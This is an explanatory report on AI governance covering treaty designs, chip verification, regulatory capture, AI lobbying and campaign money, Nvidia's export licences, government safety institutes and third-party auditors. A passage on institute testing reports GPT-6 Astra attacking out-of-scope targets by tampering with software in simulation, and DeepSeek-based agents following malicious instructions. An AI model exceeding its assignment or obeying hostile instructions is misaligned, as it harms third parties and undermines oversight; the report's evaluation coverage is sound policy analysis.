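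Britain wants an international agreement on AI when it leads the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" (UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). Under it, people could tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would report risks and incidents, independent experts could check how developers manage the risks, and AI would be kept out of the hands of bad actors. A day later, Hungary's technology minister urged the EU to start working on an international agreement of its own (UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*). Burnham would need both the United States and China to agree. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, suggests that he will probably avoid any major move at the G20 summit in Miami in December and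 aim for an agreement in Manchester in November 2027.

### Designs for an international agency

Researchers and companies have been proposing an AI agency since at least 2023, but they often mean different things by it. The least demanding version is a panel that assesses the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The UN has created one, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It can help governments agree on the facts but has no power to inspect anyone.

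In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed a body like the IAEA that could inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Chatham House judges that China cannot agree to let outsiders see confidential model weights and training processes, while the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a way around part of this problem. An international agency would certify countries instead of companies, checking whether each government enforces agreed standards on its own developers, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities rather than airlines. International inspectors would not need to see anyone's model weights. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries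 or to buy products containing AI made there, a penalty similar to the Montreal Protocol's trade measures. The penalty is the weak point, because few countries could afford to cut off trade in AI with the United States or China.

Other proposals would create a joint laboratory, modelled on the physics centre CERN, where member states would build the most advanced systems together. Members would have less reason to race against one another, but outsiders could carry on, and whoever ran the laboratory would hold enormous power. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2025 that states should prohibit large training runs until they know how to control the resulting systems. Such a ban would require more intrusive checks than any of the other proposals.

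Chatham House doubts that the UN could negotiate a strong version of any of these, because the UN usually decides by consensus, which weakens texts to what the least willing member will accept. Chatham House thinks a lasting system may come only after a crisis. Even then, negotiators would need a workable design ready, as legislators did after the drug disasters.

### What inspectors could check today

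Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of hardware, which makes it easier to monitor than germ research. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in several American laws and bills, would take 100,000 chips about 29 days, or 10,000 chips more than nine months. Newer chips need less time, but a run of this size is still hard to hide.

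Most advanced AI chips depend on a few companies. Nvidia designs the largest share, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An agency could start by counting chips as they leave the factory and requiring owners to register them. Without such a register, many chips could go undetected, as has happened under existing export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024. China also makes its own AI chips, so a count would be incomplete without its help.

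Large data centres are relatively easy to find because they can use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph their cooling equipment and power lines. But photographs can't show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

To verify how a developer has used its chips, inspectors would have to check the developer's account of its training. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a method. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were working on, and the developer would give inspectors a transcript of the data and settings it had used. Inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether the transcript produces the saved weights. They could do this in a secure facility that both sides trust, without the weights ever leaving it. The method is promising but immature,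 and governments have not put it into routine use. Under an agreement signed today, inspectors could count chips and watch buildings fairly well, but they would have to take much of what happens inside those buildings on trust.

Monitoring would also become harder over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If a dangerous model one day needed only 10^24 operations, 1,000 H100 chips could train it in 29 days, and there are far too many clusters of that size for inspectors to watch. Inspectors can count the chips needed for training, somewhat as they count uranium, but a trained model is a file that a thief can copy, which makes it more like a pathogen.

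### The American objection

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Vice President JD Vance had argued in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off and that American AI must not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship" (Computer Weekly).

There is a serious case against a world agency for AI. The United States leads in AI and can already regulate its own companies through an elected government. A world agency would give rivals a say over American technology, and its inspectors might pass secrets to their own governments. If the agency could not inspect Chinese laboratories as well as American ones, the agreement would restrain only the country that kept its word, as the Biological Weapons Convention did in the 1970s. The country that broke the agreement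 might then gain an irreversible lead. International rules are also slow to change, so a mistake in them could delay new medicines or defences against cyberattack for years.

This argument is strong against an agreement that nobody can check, but weaker against verified limits, because good verification would protect the United States if another country cheated. The appeal to domestic regulation would also be more convincing if Congress had passed a frontier safety law. If the main danger is loss of control, American laws can't stop an accident in another country from harming the United States.

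The concern about secrets is real, but an earlier Republican administration managed it. In 1987 Ronald Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to eliminate a class of missiles. It let Soviet inspectors live beside a rocket-motor plant in Utah and check what left it, while Americans did the same at a plant in Votkinsk. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The on-site inspections ended in 2001. By the American account, Russia began testing a banned missile several years later, and the treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of building it.

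## Regulatory capture: how it works and how far it has gone

A treaty on AI would bind governments, but each government would have to enforce it against its own companies, and those companies have good reason to influence the enforcement. Regulatory capture happens when that influence turns rules away from the public interest, and it doesn't require bribery or any other crime. Supporters and opponents of AI laws accuse each other of serving the industry, so it matters what "capture" means and what would count as proof of it.

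### From Stigler to a standard of proof

The modern theory begins with the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which concluded that, in general, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Stigler treated regulation as something politicians supply and industries demand. An industry might want a subsidy or help keeping prices up, but barriers to new competitors can be worth even more. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) relies on Stigler's conclusion to argue against new technology laws.

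Industries tend to influence regulation more than the public does because their gains are concentrated and the public's losses are dispersed. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $5 a year and gives each of five companies $100 million a year. Together, the households lose as much as the companies gain. But a household has little reason to spend an afternoon fighting over $5, while each company can justify paying for lobbyists. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where railways' typical hauls were too long for trucks to compete.

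With AI safety, the public's loss is even harder to notice than a $5 loss, because a weaker testing rule may slightly raise the chance of a disaster without directly taking money from anyone. But Stigler's logic applies less well once people are frightened, as the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 show.

Stigler said little about how an industry gets its way inside an agency. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole proposed a mechanism in 1991, in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*. In their model, a company knows something that the legislature does not, such as its true costs. An agency sometimes finds out and can prove it, but it can also report that it found nothing. If the company benefits from the agency's silence, it can share some of that benefit with the agency. The legislature can respond by making honesty more rewarding to the agency than silence, or by reducing what the company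 stands to gain.

For an illustration with invented numbers, imagine an official who finds a test result that would delay a new model, at a cost to its developer of $500 million. The developer can't simply hand over cash. It has to use indirect favours, such as the prospect of a well-paid job, and these are an inefficient way to pay someone. But even a favour that delivers only 1% of the $500 million to the official is worth $5 million, or 25 years' pay for someone who earns $200,000. The official's reward for honest reporting must outweigh that. More generally, honesty pays if

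R + qL > kS

where S is the company's stake, k is the share of it that can reach the official, R is the reward for reporting, q is the chance that someone exposes a cover-up, and L is what exposure would cost the official. If there is a 20% chance of exposure and it would cost the official $3 million in lost earnings, the fear of exposure counts for only $600,000. The reward would have to exceed $4.4 million, and no government pays bonuses like that.

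The model leaves out conscience and professional pride, which is probably why most officials are more honest than it predicts. But it shows why capture could be hard to prevent in frontier AI. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on private regulators for AI, warns that if companies gain enough from being first to market, their rewards to regulators "may overpower any incentives the government might offer".

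An agency can also lose control of a rule through an open process. In 2010 the law professor Wendy Wagner described "information capture", in which companies gain influence through the volume and complexity of what they submit. American agencies have to consider public comments and answer the significant ones, or a court may strike the rule down. Companies face no penalty for submitting too much, so they can file thousands of pages that exhaust officials and drive out groups with small budgets. In a later study of about 90 rules on toxic air pollution, Wagner and two colleagues found that industry had filed roughly four-fifths of the comments.

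For regulators of frontier AI, too little information is probably a bigger problem than too much. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy. In nine interviews, experts raised what the paper calls information management, which usually means withholding facts that regulators need. One expert cited OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about earlier models.

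Cultural capture is harder to detect and prove, because a captured official behaves much like one who has simply heard a good argument. The law professor James Kwak used the term to explain why American financial regulators had been so lenient before the crisis of 2008. Officials tend to agree with people they admire, know socially or regard as belonging to the same group, and they may sincerely believe they are serving the public. Experts in seven of the 17 interviews worried about the status of AI executives and engineers, and one described politicians who wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

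*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets out a test meant to stop people from calling any rule they dislike "capture". An accuser must say what the public interest requires, in terms that evidence could overturn, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. The accuser must also show that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. Showing that a rule benefits a company isn't enough, because the same rule may also benefit the public. The book also distinguishes strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which makes regulation worse but still worth having.

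Mistral, a French AI developer, is an example of how influence can fall short of capture. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became one of the company's advisers and shareholders. According to Wei and colleagues, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from its requirements. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy backed self-regulation for general-purpose models. The final Act instead put binding duties on these models, with lighter ones for some open-source models. The intent to influence the Act and the lobbying were clear, but Mistral did not get most of the policy change it wanted.

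### Two opposite accusations

Some critics say AI companies weaken or block rules. Others say large AI companies welcome rules because smaller rivals will find it harder to comply. Carpenter calls the weakening of rules "corrosive capture", while using rules against rivals is closer to Stigler's idea of capture.

Dickinson fears that new laws will entrench the largest technology companies, and would rather have courts apply old, general principles, such as liability for harm. For example, if every developer needs a compliance programme that costs $2 million a year, the cost is 0.4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 20% for one that takes in $10 million. People who suspected large AI companies of seeking regulation to gain this advantage often pointed to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license powerful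 models.

Later events don't fit that suspicion well. A month after Altman's testimony, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften parts of the AI Act. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Congress never created the agency. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

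Most of the experts interviewed feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars. This is still a good argument about frontier developers, but it is less convincing for companies that build small models or adapt someone else's. Another said that developers had no reason to seek protection because they had not yet commercialised their products, but they have since done so.

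A company may also support a rule for legitimate reasons. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts the technology for a particular use. Well-placed safety standards for both companies can leave both better off than no regulation, because each commits to a level of safety that the other can count on. But a weak standard that applies only to the specialist can backfire. One expert in the interviews said that industry wanted something similar, with duties moved from developers to the businesses that deploy their models.

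Accusations of capture can also be a lobbying tactic. A post on the LessWrong forum uses the term *reverse regulatory capture* for industry interests complaining of capture to defeat regulation. Wei and colleagues doubt that some companies' complaints are sincere, and cite research on Boston, where talk of capture helped justify deregulating taxis.

Some kinds of evidence would help to tell the two accusations apart:

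| Evidence | If companies are weakening the rules | If large companies are using rules against rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Exemptions free even the largest developers | Fixed costs fall on small companies as well |
| What large companies ask for in private | Delays, vaguer duties, lower fines | Licences, or a legal duty to copy their own practices |
| How they react to an exemption for small companies | They try to widen it | They oppose it |
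| What happens once the law applies | Hardly anyone changes anything | Large developers change little, and small ones close or sell up |

American frontier laws look more like the middle column. The heavier duties in California and Illinois apply only to companies above a revenue threshold, so they seem unlikely to be meant to drive out start-ups, though they could still hurt a challenger that has just crossed the threshold. Over the past two years, governors and legislators have mostly removed or postponed duties, as one would expect if companies were weakening the rules.

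New York's RAISE Act shows how hard it is to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. The industry wanted a weaker bill, and amendments weakened it in developers' favour. But anyone alleging capture would have to show that the companies' efforts caused the amendments, and that Governor Hochul would not have asked for them anyway to match California's law. They would also have to argue that the original bill served the public better, which its opponents deny.

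Industries other than AI might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, the healthcare industry and many others, who could use a central regulator to protect themselves from it. This is a serious concern for rules on who may give legal or medical advice, but less so for a duty to test whether models can help people make biological weapons, because such a duty would do little to protect lawyers' income.

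### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in January and February 2024, showing each a list of ways industry can influence policy and asking which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, ordinary advocacy in 13, and influence through academic research in 10. One former congressional staffer complained that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than anyone else present. Other experts worried that companies' voluntary safety policies would set the agenda for regulation. That worry seems to have been justified, since California's SB 53 later based many of developers' legal duties on the frameworks they publish themselves.

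Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured. The sample was small and not random, and the researchers left out anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Showing people a list also makes them more likely to mention what is on it. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how influence works than of how much there is.

According to figures from Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. In the same year, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry. *MIT Technology Review* reported that OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying grew from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. These numbers show unequal access, though officials can also learn from meeting with a company that a rule won't work.

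*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) tries to count signs of capture in the news. The team listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 articles. Experts had collected 25, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the AI Act negotiations and three international summits. The team found 249 instances. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate, such as claims that regulation stifles innovation, and evasion of existing laws on subjects like privacy and copyright.

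The results depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that the experts had collected but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. Two people labelled each article independently. At first, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, but another team might have settled on different labels.

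The list is also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition. It includes breaking copyright law, which is different from shaping the law in one's favour. Birhane and colleagues call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but acknowledge that they did not measure its extent or its effect on policy. The list is a useful guide to what to look for, but the total of 249 is weak evidence of how far capture has gone.

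*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to directly testing the theory of information capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material. The study collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and extracted the sources they cited. Businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups, though the theory would predict comments full of technical material. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

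That finding is only partly reassuring. Tran and colleagues counted citations, so they could not tell whether a source was accurate or changed an official's mind. They also left out reports attached to comments as supplements, and bulky attachments were part of Wagner's concern. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may be leaving the more demanding work to them. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, where nobody else can check it.

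Companies can use arguments about safety to hold off regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu between technology that helps a company avoid an existing law and efforts to change what the law will be. As an example of avoidance, they suggest that a company can use encryption both to protect its customers and to put data beyond the reach of privacy rules. As an example of change, they quote Anthropic's response to California's SB 1047, in which Anthropic wrote that the immaturity of AI evaluations "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

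Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety tools are useless or the argument insincere. The argument is largely correct, since a law that locked in a bad test could do harm. What a company will accept in the meantime matters most. Anthropic asked for changes that narrowed SB 1047. After legislators made many of them, it told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company that called the science immature and also opposed every interim measure, including a duty to give outside testers access, would deserve more suspicion.

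### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political groups backed by AI money took opposite sides in the midterm elections of November 2026. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation, and its backers included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stricter rules, and its donors included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition has limited effect in practice, because a grant for other work can free up other donors' money for elections.

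| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled |
| Prominent win | Scott Wiener, author of California's AI safety bills | The defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act |
| Prominent loss | Bores | Darline Graham, a Senate candidate in South Carolina |

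These figures come from a post-election report carried by NDTV Profit, and Public First's total is self-reported. Win rates are a poor measure of either network's influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million on his behalf. Leading the Future was following the cryptocurrency industry's main group, which builds up a large fund and uses it to punish opponents and reward allies. If this works, other legislators will avoid offending the AI industry even when no one spends money against them. But the race also mobilised supporters of AI safety, and some of Leading the Future's donors backed away. Brockman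 dropped a plan to give another $25 million, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said that he would not donate again.

The industry's money also did not reliably change what politicians said. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main beneficiaries in the House, called for federal "guardrails". Voters were increasingly wary of AI, so candidates had reason to avoid endorsing the industry's views even while accepting its help.

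Public First's spending raises the question of whether Anthropic wants rules that would hurt its rivals. A company that already does much of what a law would require has less to lose from it than one that doesn't, and may benefit when competitors have to catch up. But these laws would bind Anthropic too, and a company that wanted to protect the public would behave much the same way. The best test will be whether Anthropic supports rules that burden it in particular.

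The two networks spent similar amounts, but their spending may not have had equal effects. Opponents of a federal bill only have to stop it at one stage, for example with a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto, so money probably goes further in blocking a law than in passing one. This is another reason to expect AI companies to weaken rules more often than they use them against rivals.

### Nvidia's export licences

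Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has had a more direct way to influence policy than elections, because it has been able to make its case to the president in person. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed a less powerful chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that it would need a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia said the decision could cost it up to $5.5 billion that quarter.

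Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued publicly against the restriction and met Trump at the White House in July. Within days, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. In August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 to approved customers in China, this time for a 25% share. In January 2026 the Commerce Department, whose default had been to refuse licences for such chips, began judging applications case by case, subject to conditions.

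Nvidia plainly tried to change the policy, and the policy moved a long way in its favour. It is less certain that Nvidia caused the change. American officials linked the decision on the H20 to trade talks in which they wanted China to keep supplying rare-earth minerals, so they might have reversed the policy without Huang's visit. People also disagree about whether the change served the public interest. Huang argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei and encourage Chinese developers to abandon American technology. Critics replied that the chips would help China's armed forces and its AI developers to catch up.

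The case is strong evidence of direct access but only suggests capture. Few opponents of the sales could have taken their argument to the president in person. The revenue-sharing deals also gave the government a financial interest in approving exports it had restricted for national security reasons. If states ever try to limit AI development by controlling chips, the officials who grant the licences will face similar pressure.

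### Remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt. Governments can publish officials' meetings with companies and the drafts that lobbyists send them. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that this would be enough. One thought that publishing lobbyists' meetings would help slightly, and another had been to dinners that stretched the limits on gifts as far as possible. But disclosure helps outsiders find evidence of capture. Campaigners could calculate industry's 77% share of Commission meetings only because senior officials have to register them. In the example of the concealed test result, more openness raises q, the chance of exposure.

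Cooling-off periods restrict the jobs that officials can take after they leave. They are meant to reduce k, the share of a company's stake that can reach an official. American law already bars senior federal officials from lobbying their old agency for a year, and the most senior for two. But it generally lets them take a job with a company they used to regulate and advise it behind the scenes, so the job loses little of its value as a favour. Some evidence suggests that the prospect of such jobs influences officials' decisions. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

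However, Ed deHaan and colleagues found in a 2015 study that the prospect of a private job seemed to make lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission enforce the law more aggressively, perhaps because doing so advertised their skill. A long ban would also make recruitment harder for regulators like the AI Office, which already struggles to attract specialists. A shorter ban that covered advice as well as lobbying, and applied mainly to officials who had decided cases about the company, would probably do more good relative to its drawbacks.

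Governments can also give public-interest groups a formal role in regulation. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that such groups should see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with companies, and be able to sue when it fails to act. An official who hid a bad test result would then risk being exposed by a group that had the same file. In many American states, a public advocate already plays a similar role for electricity and gas, arguing against price rises on behalf of customers.

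A right to sue would have let the Midas Project take its complaint about OpenAI to court instead of waiting for California's attorney general. Giving such groups access to a company's secrets is harder, because every additional reader makes a leak more likely. The groups also need funding, and one that depends on a developer's donations may hesitate to criticise that developer, even if nobody asks it to stay quiet. One interviewed expert said that the most important stage may come before a legislative proposal exists, when officials are still deciding how to frame the problem and companies are often the ones meeting with them. Companies are also overrepresented in standards committees, because they can afford to send more people.

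Independent funding would help both the groups and the regulators. Wei and colleagues recommend public money for government expertise, and access to data and computing power for academics, so that neither the government nor academics have to rely on companies. A compulsory levy on developers could pay for this, but it should come without promises about how quickly the regulator will approve anything. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992 in return for deadlines on its reviews. Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

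*Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments license competing private regulators and supervise them instead of supervising every developer. Having several regulators would give a government more sources of information. But the regulators would sell their services to the companies they regulate, a conflict of interest that independent auditors also face.

Birhane and colleagues recommend learning from tobacco control, where public-health researchers have called for binding rules on contact between officials and the industry. Health ministries can keep tobacco companies at a distance because they don't need the companies' help to know that smoking kills, but an AI regulator that refused to talk to developers would know very little about their models. A regulator that does talk to developers can still insist on written records of the meetings and on hearing from a company's critics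 before it decides.

None of these measures does much about cultural capture, which many of the interviewed experts thought targeted remedies largely could not fix. In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued that existing proposals for preventing capture fall short. He is right if the aim is to eliminate capture. A company with billions of dollars at stake will look for a way around any single rule, and several of the remedies make regulators slower or less expert.

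Capture is a matter of degree, and weak capture is no reason to give up on regulation. Even as amended, the RAISE Act gives New York more information about frontier models than it would have without a law. Strong capture would be if companies brought about a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and put very little in their place, which could leave the public worse off than if Congress had done nothing.

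## New institutions: safety institutes and independent auditors

Regulators are easier to capture when they depend on developers for information about AI models. Governments and companies have tried to reduce this dependence with new bodies that know the technology well. The main ones are government safety institutes, which usually have no power to compel or punish developers, and independent auditors.

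### Testing by invitation

Britain opened its safety institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That year it reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its staff test whether models can help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons, and how easily users can defeat a model's safeguards. They also look for signs that a model could escape its developer's control. The American institute, now called CAISI, does similar work with more emphasis on national security and on comparing American models with Chinese ones. Its $15 million budget is about a sixth of the British institute's.

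Neither institute has a legal right to see an unreleased model. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give the American institute access to their major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Anthropic had already let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June. Companies have good reasons to agree, because the testing is free and government specialists know things about weapons and hacking that a company can't lawfully find out.

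A developer faces no penalty for refusing to give an institute access to a model before release. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, *Politico* reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the British institute this access. An institute can test the public version of a model like any other customer, but only with the safeguards on. If a developer publishes the weights, an institute can test the model without permission. In 2025 CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way and found that agents built on the most secure of them were about 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. Most of the leading American developers keep the weights of their best models secret, so institutes depend more on their consent.

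A British test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026 shows what an institute can find when a company does cooperate. Before the model's release, testers ran it in a simulation with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The results suggest that the newer model was more likely to exceed its instructions, though they don't show how often it would do so in ordinary use. If OpenAI had run the same test itself, outsiders would have had to trust the company's account of the result.

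There is no clear public sign that the finding changed Astra's release. OpenAI began rolling the model out on 3 September, and the institute reported its results on the 28th. OpenAI may have seen the results earlier, and it did restrict Astra's most powerful hacking abilities, but it had classified the model under its own risk framework, which could explain the restrictions. The best-documented effects of such tests are repairs. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer, which together could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. An institute would need much more influence to get a company to delay a release for months than to get it to fix an embarrassing flaw in a day.

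### What consent costs

If an institute that depends on a company's consent for access publishes a damning report or leaks a secret, the company may give it less time with the next model, an inferior version, or no access at all. The institute's staff can understand this without being threatened, and they may soften their criticism or keep it private. Outsiders then can't easily tell whether a mild report means that the model is safe or that the institute was being cautious.

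But relying on companies' consent also has advantages. Engineers talk more openly to testers who can't fine their employer, and a company can hand over an early version of a model without worrying that every flaw will become evidence against it. The EU's AI Office can demand a model's weights, but it has fewer specialists than the British institute, and a company that expects a fine will send lawyers to the meeting. The best arrangement might be to require companies by law to give an institute access, and to have a separate regulator decide on punishment. The institute could then publish a harsh finding without losing its access, though companies would be less open with it if they knew the regulator would read everything.

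The institutes also depend on their governments, which can change what they do without the legislature's approval because neither institute has a founding statute. When the British government replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, it also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later, the US Commerce Department dropped "safety" from its institute's name and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Both institutes kept testing for dangerous capabilities, but a future government could stop the testing just as easily.

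### A market in regulators

Even a well-funded institute can examine only a few models at a time. *Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes competing private regulators, which could bring in more expertise. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and the private regulators would work out how to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, which would compete by finding cheaper or less intrusive methods that still meet the government's targets. The government would check the regulators' results and could withdraw a regulator's licence.

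A private regulator could pay engineers what AI companies pay them and change its methods in weeks instead of waiting for a legislature. The government would supervise perhaps five regulators and would need to judge only whether they met their targets. However, the government can't wait for catastrophes to show whether a regulator is doing its job, so it would have to rely on a substitute measure, such as test results, and would need expertise to choose it.

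Developers would also prefer a lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities paid credit rating agencies to rate them and could switch to a more lenient agency. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by withdrawing regulators' licences. *Both eyes open*, which models such a market, warns against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because developers would learn how hard the regulators look and adjust to it. It recommends that the government reward regulators unless it finds that they missed something they should have caught, which requires someone to repeat part of the regulators' work.

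### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor since the 1990s. Factories chose and paid the auditors themselves. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator, and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly placed 233 of 473 factories under new rules for two years, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

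- Each factory got an auditor chosen at random and could not replace it.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the factory.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, or fine solid matter in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, as if the auditors had worked backwards from it. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limits. Firms that audited factories under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from using better auditors.

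Factories under the new rules also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, but it tended to reserve these penalties for extreme violations, so honest reports increased the threat of punishment most for the worst polluters.

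The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The earlier model of a tempted official, adapted for auditors, explains why the parts might reinforce one another. As before, q is the chance that someone exposes a cover-up, and L is what exposure would cost. An auditor that reports a serious problem also runs an extra chance, d, of losing the client, whose future business is worth V. Honesty pays when

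qL > dV

Suppose an AI auditor expects $20 million of future business from one developer and has a 50% chance of losing it after a critical report. Honesty then costs the auditor $10 million on average. If there is only a 5% chance that anyone would expose a false report, exposure would have to cost the auditor $200 million to make honesty worthwhile. Re-checks that raised the chance of exposure to 50% would lower that figure to $20 million. If auditors were assigned at random and paid centrally, honesty would cost the auditor almost nothing, so even a small risk of exposure would be enough. Professional pride keeps many auditors honest, but the Gujarat results suggest that pride is not enough when clients can shop around for an auditor.

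### Boeing's employees as certifiers

The 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when the checkers work for the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' engineers approve some parts of an aircraft on its behalf. Boeing has paid its own engineers for this work throughout, but until 2009 the FAA appointed them and they reported to the FAA. Under a new arrangement that year, Boeing chose and managed them. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

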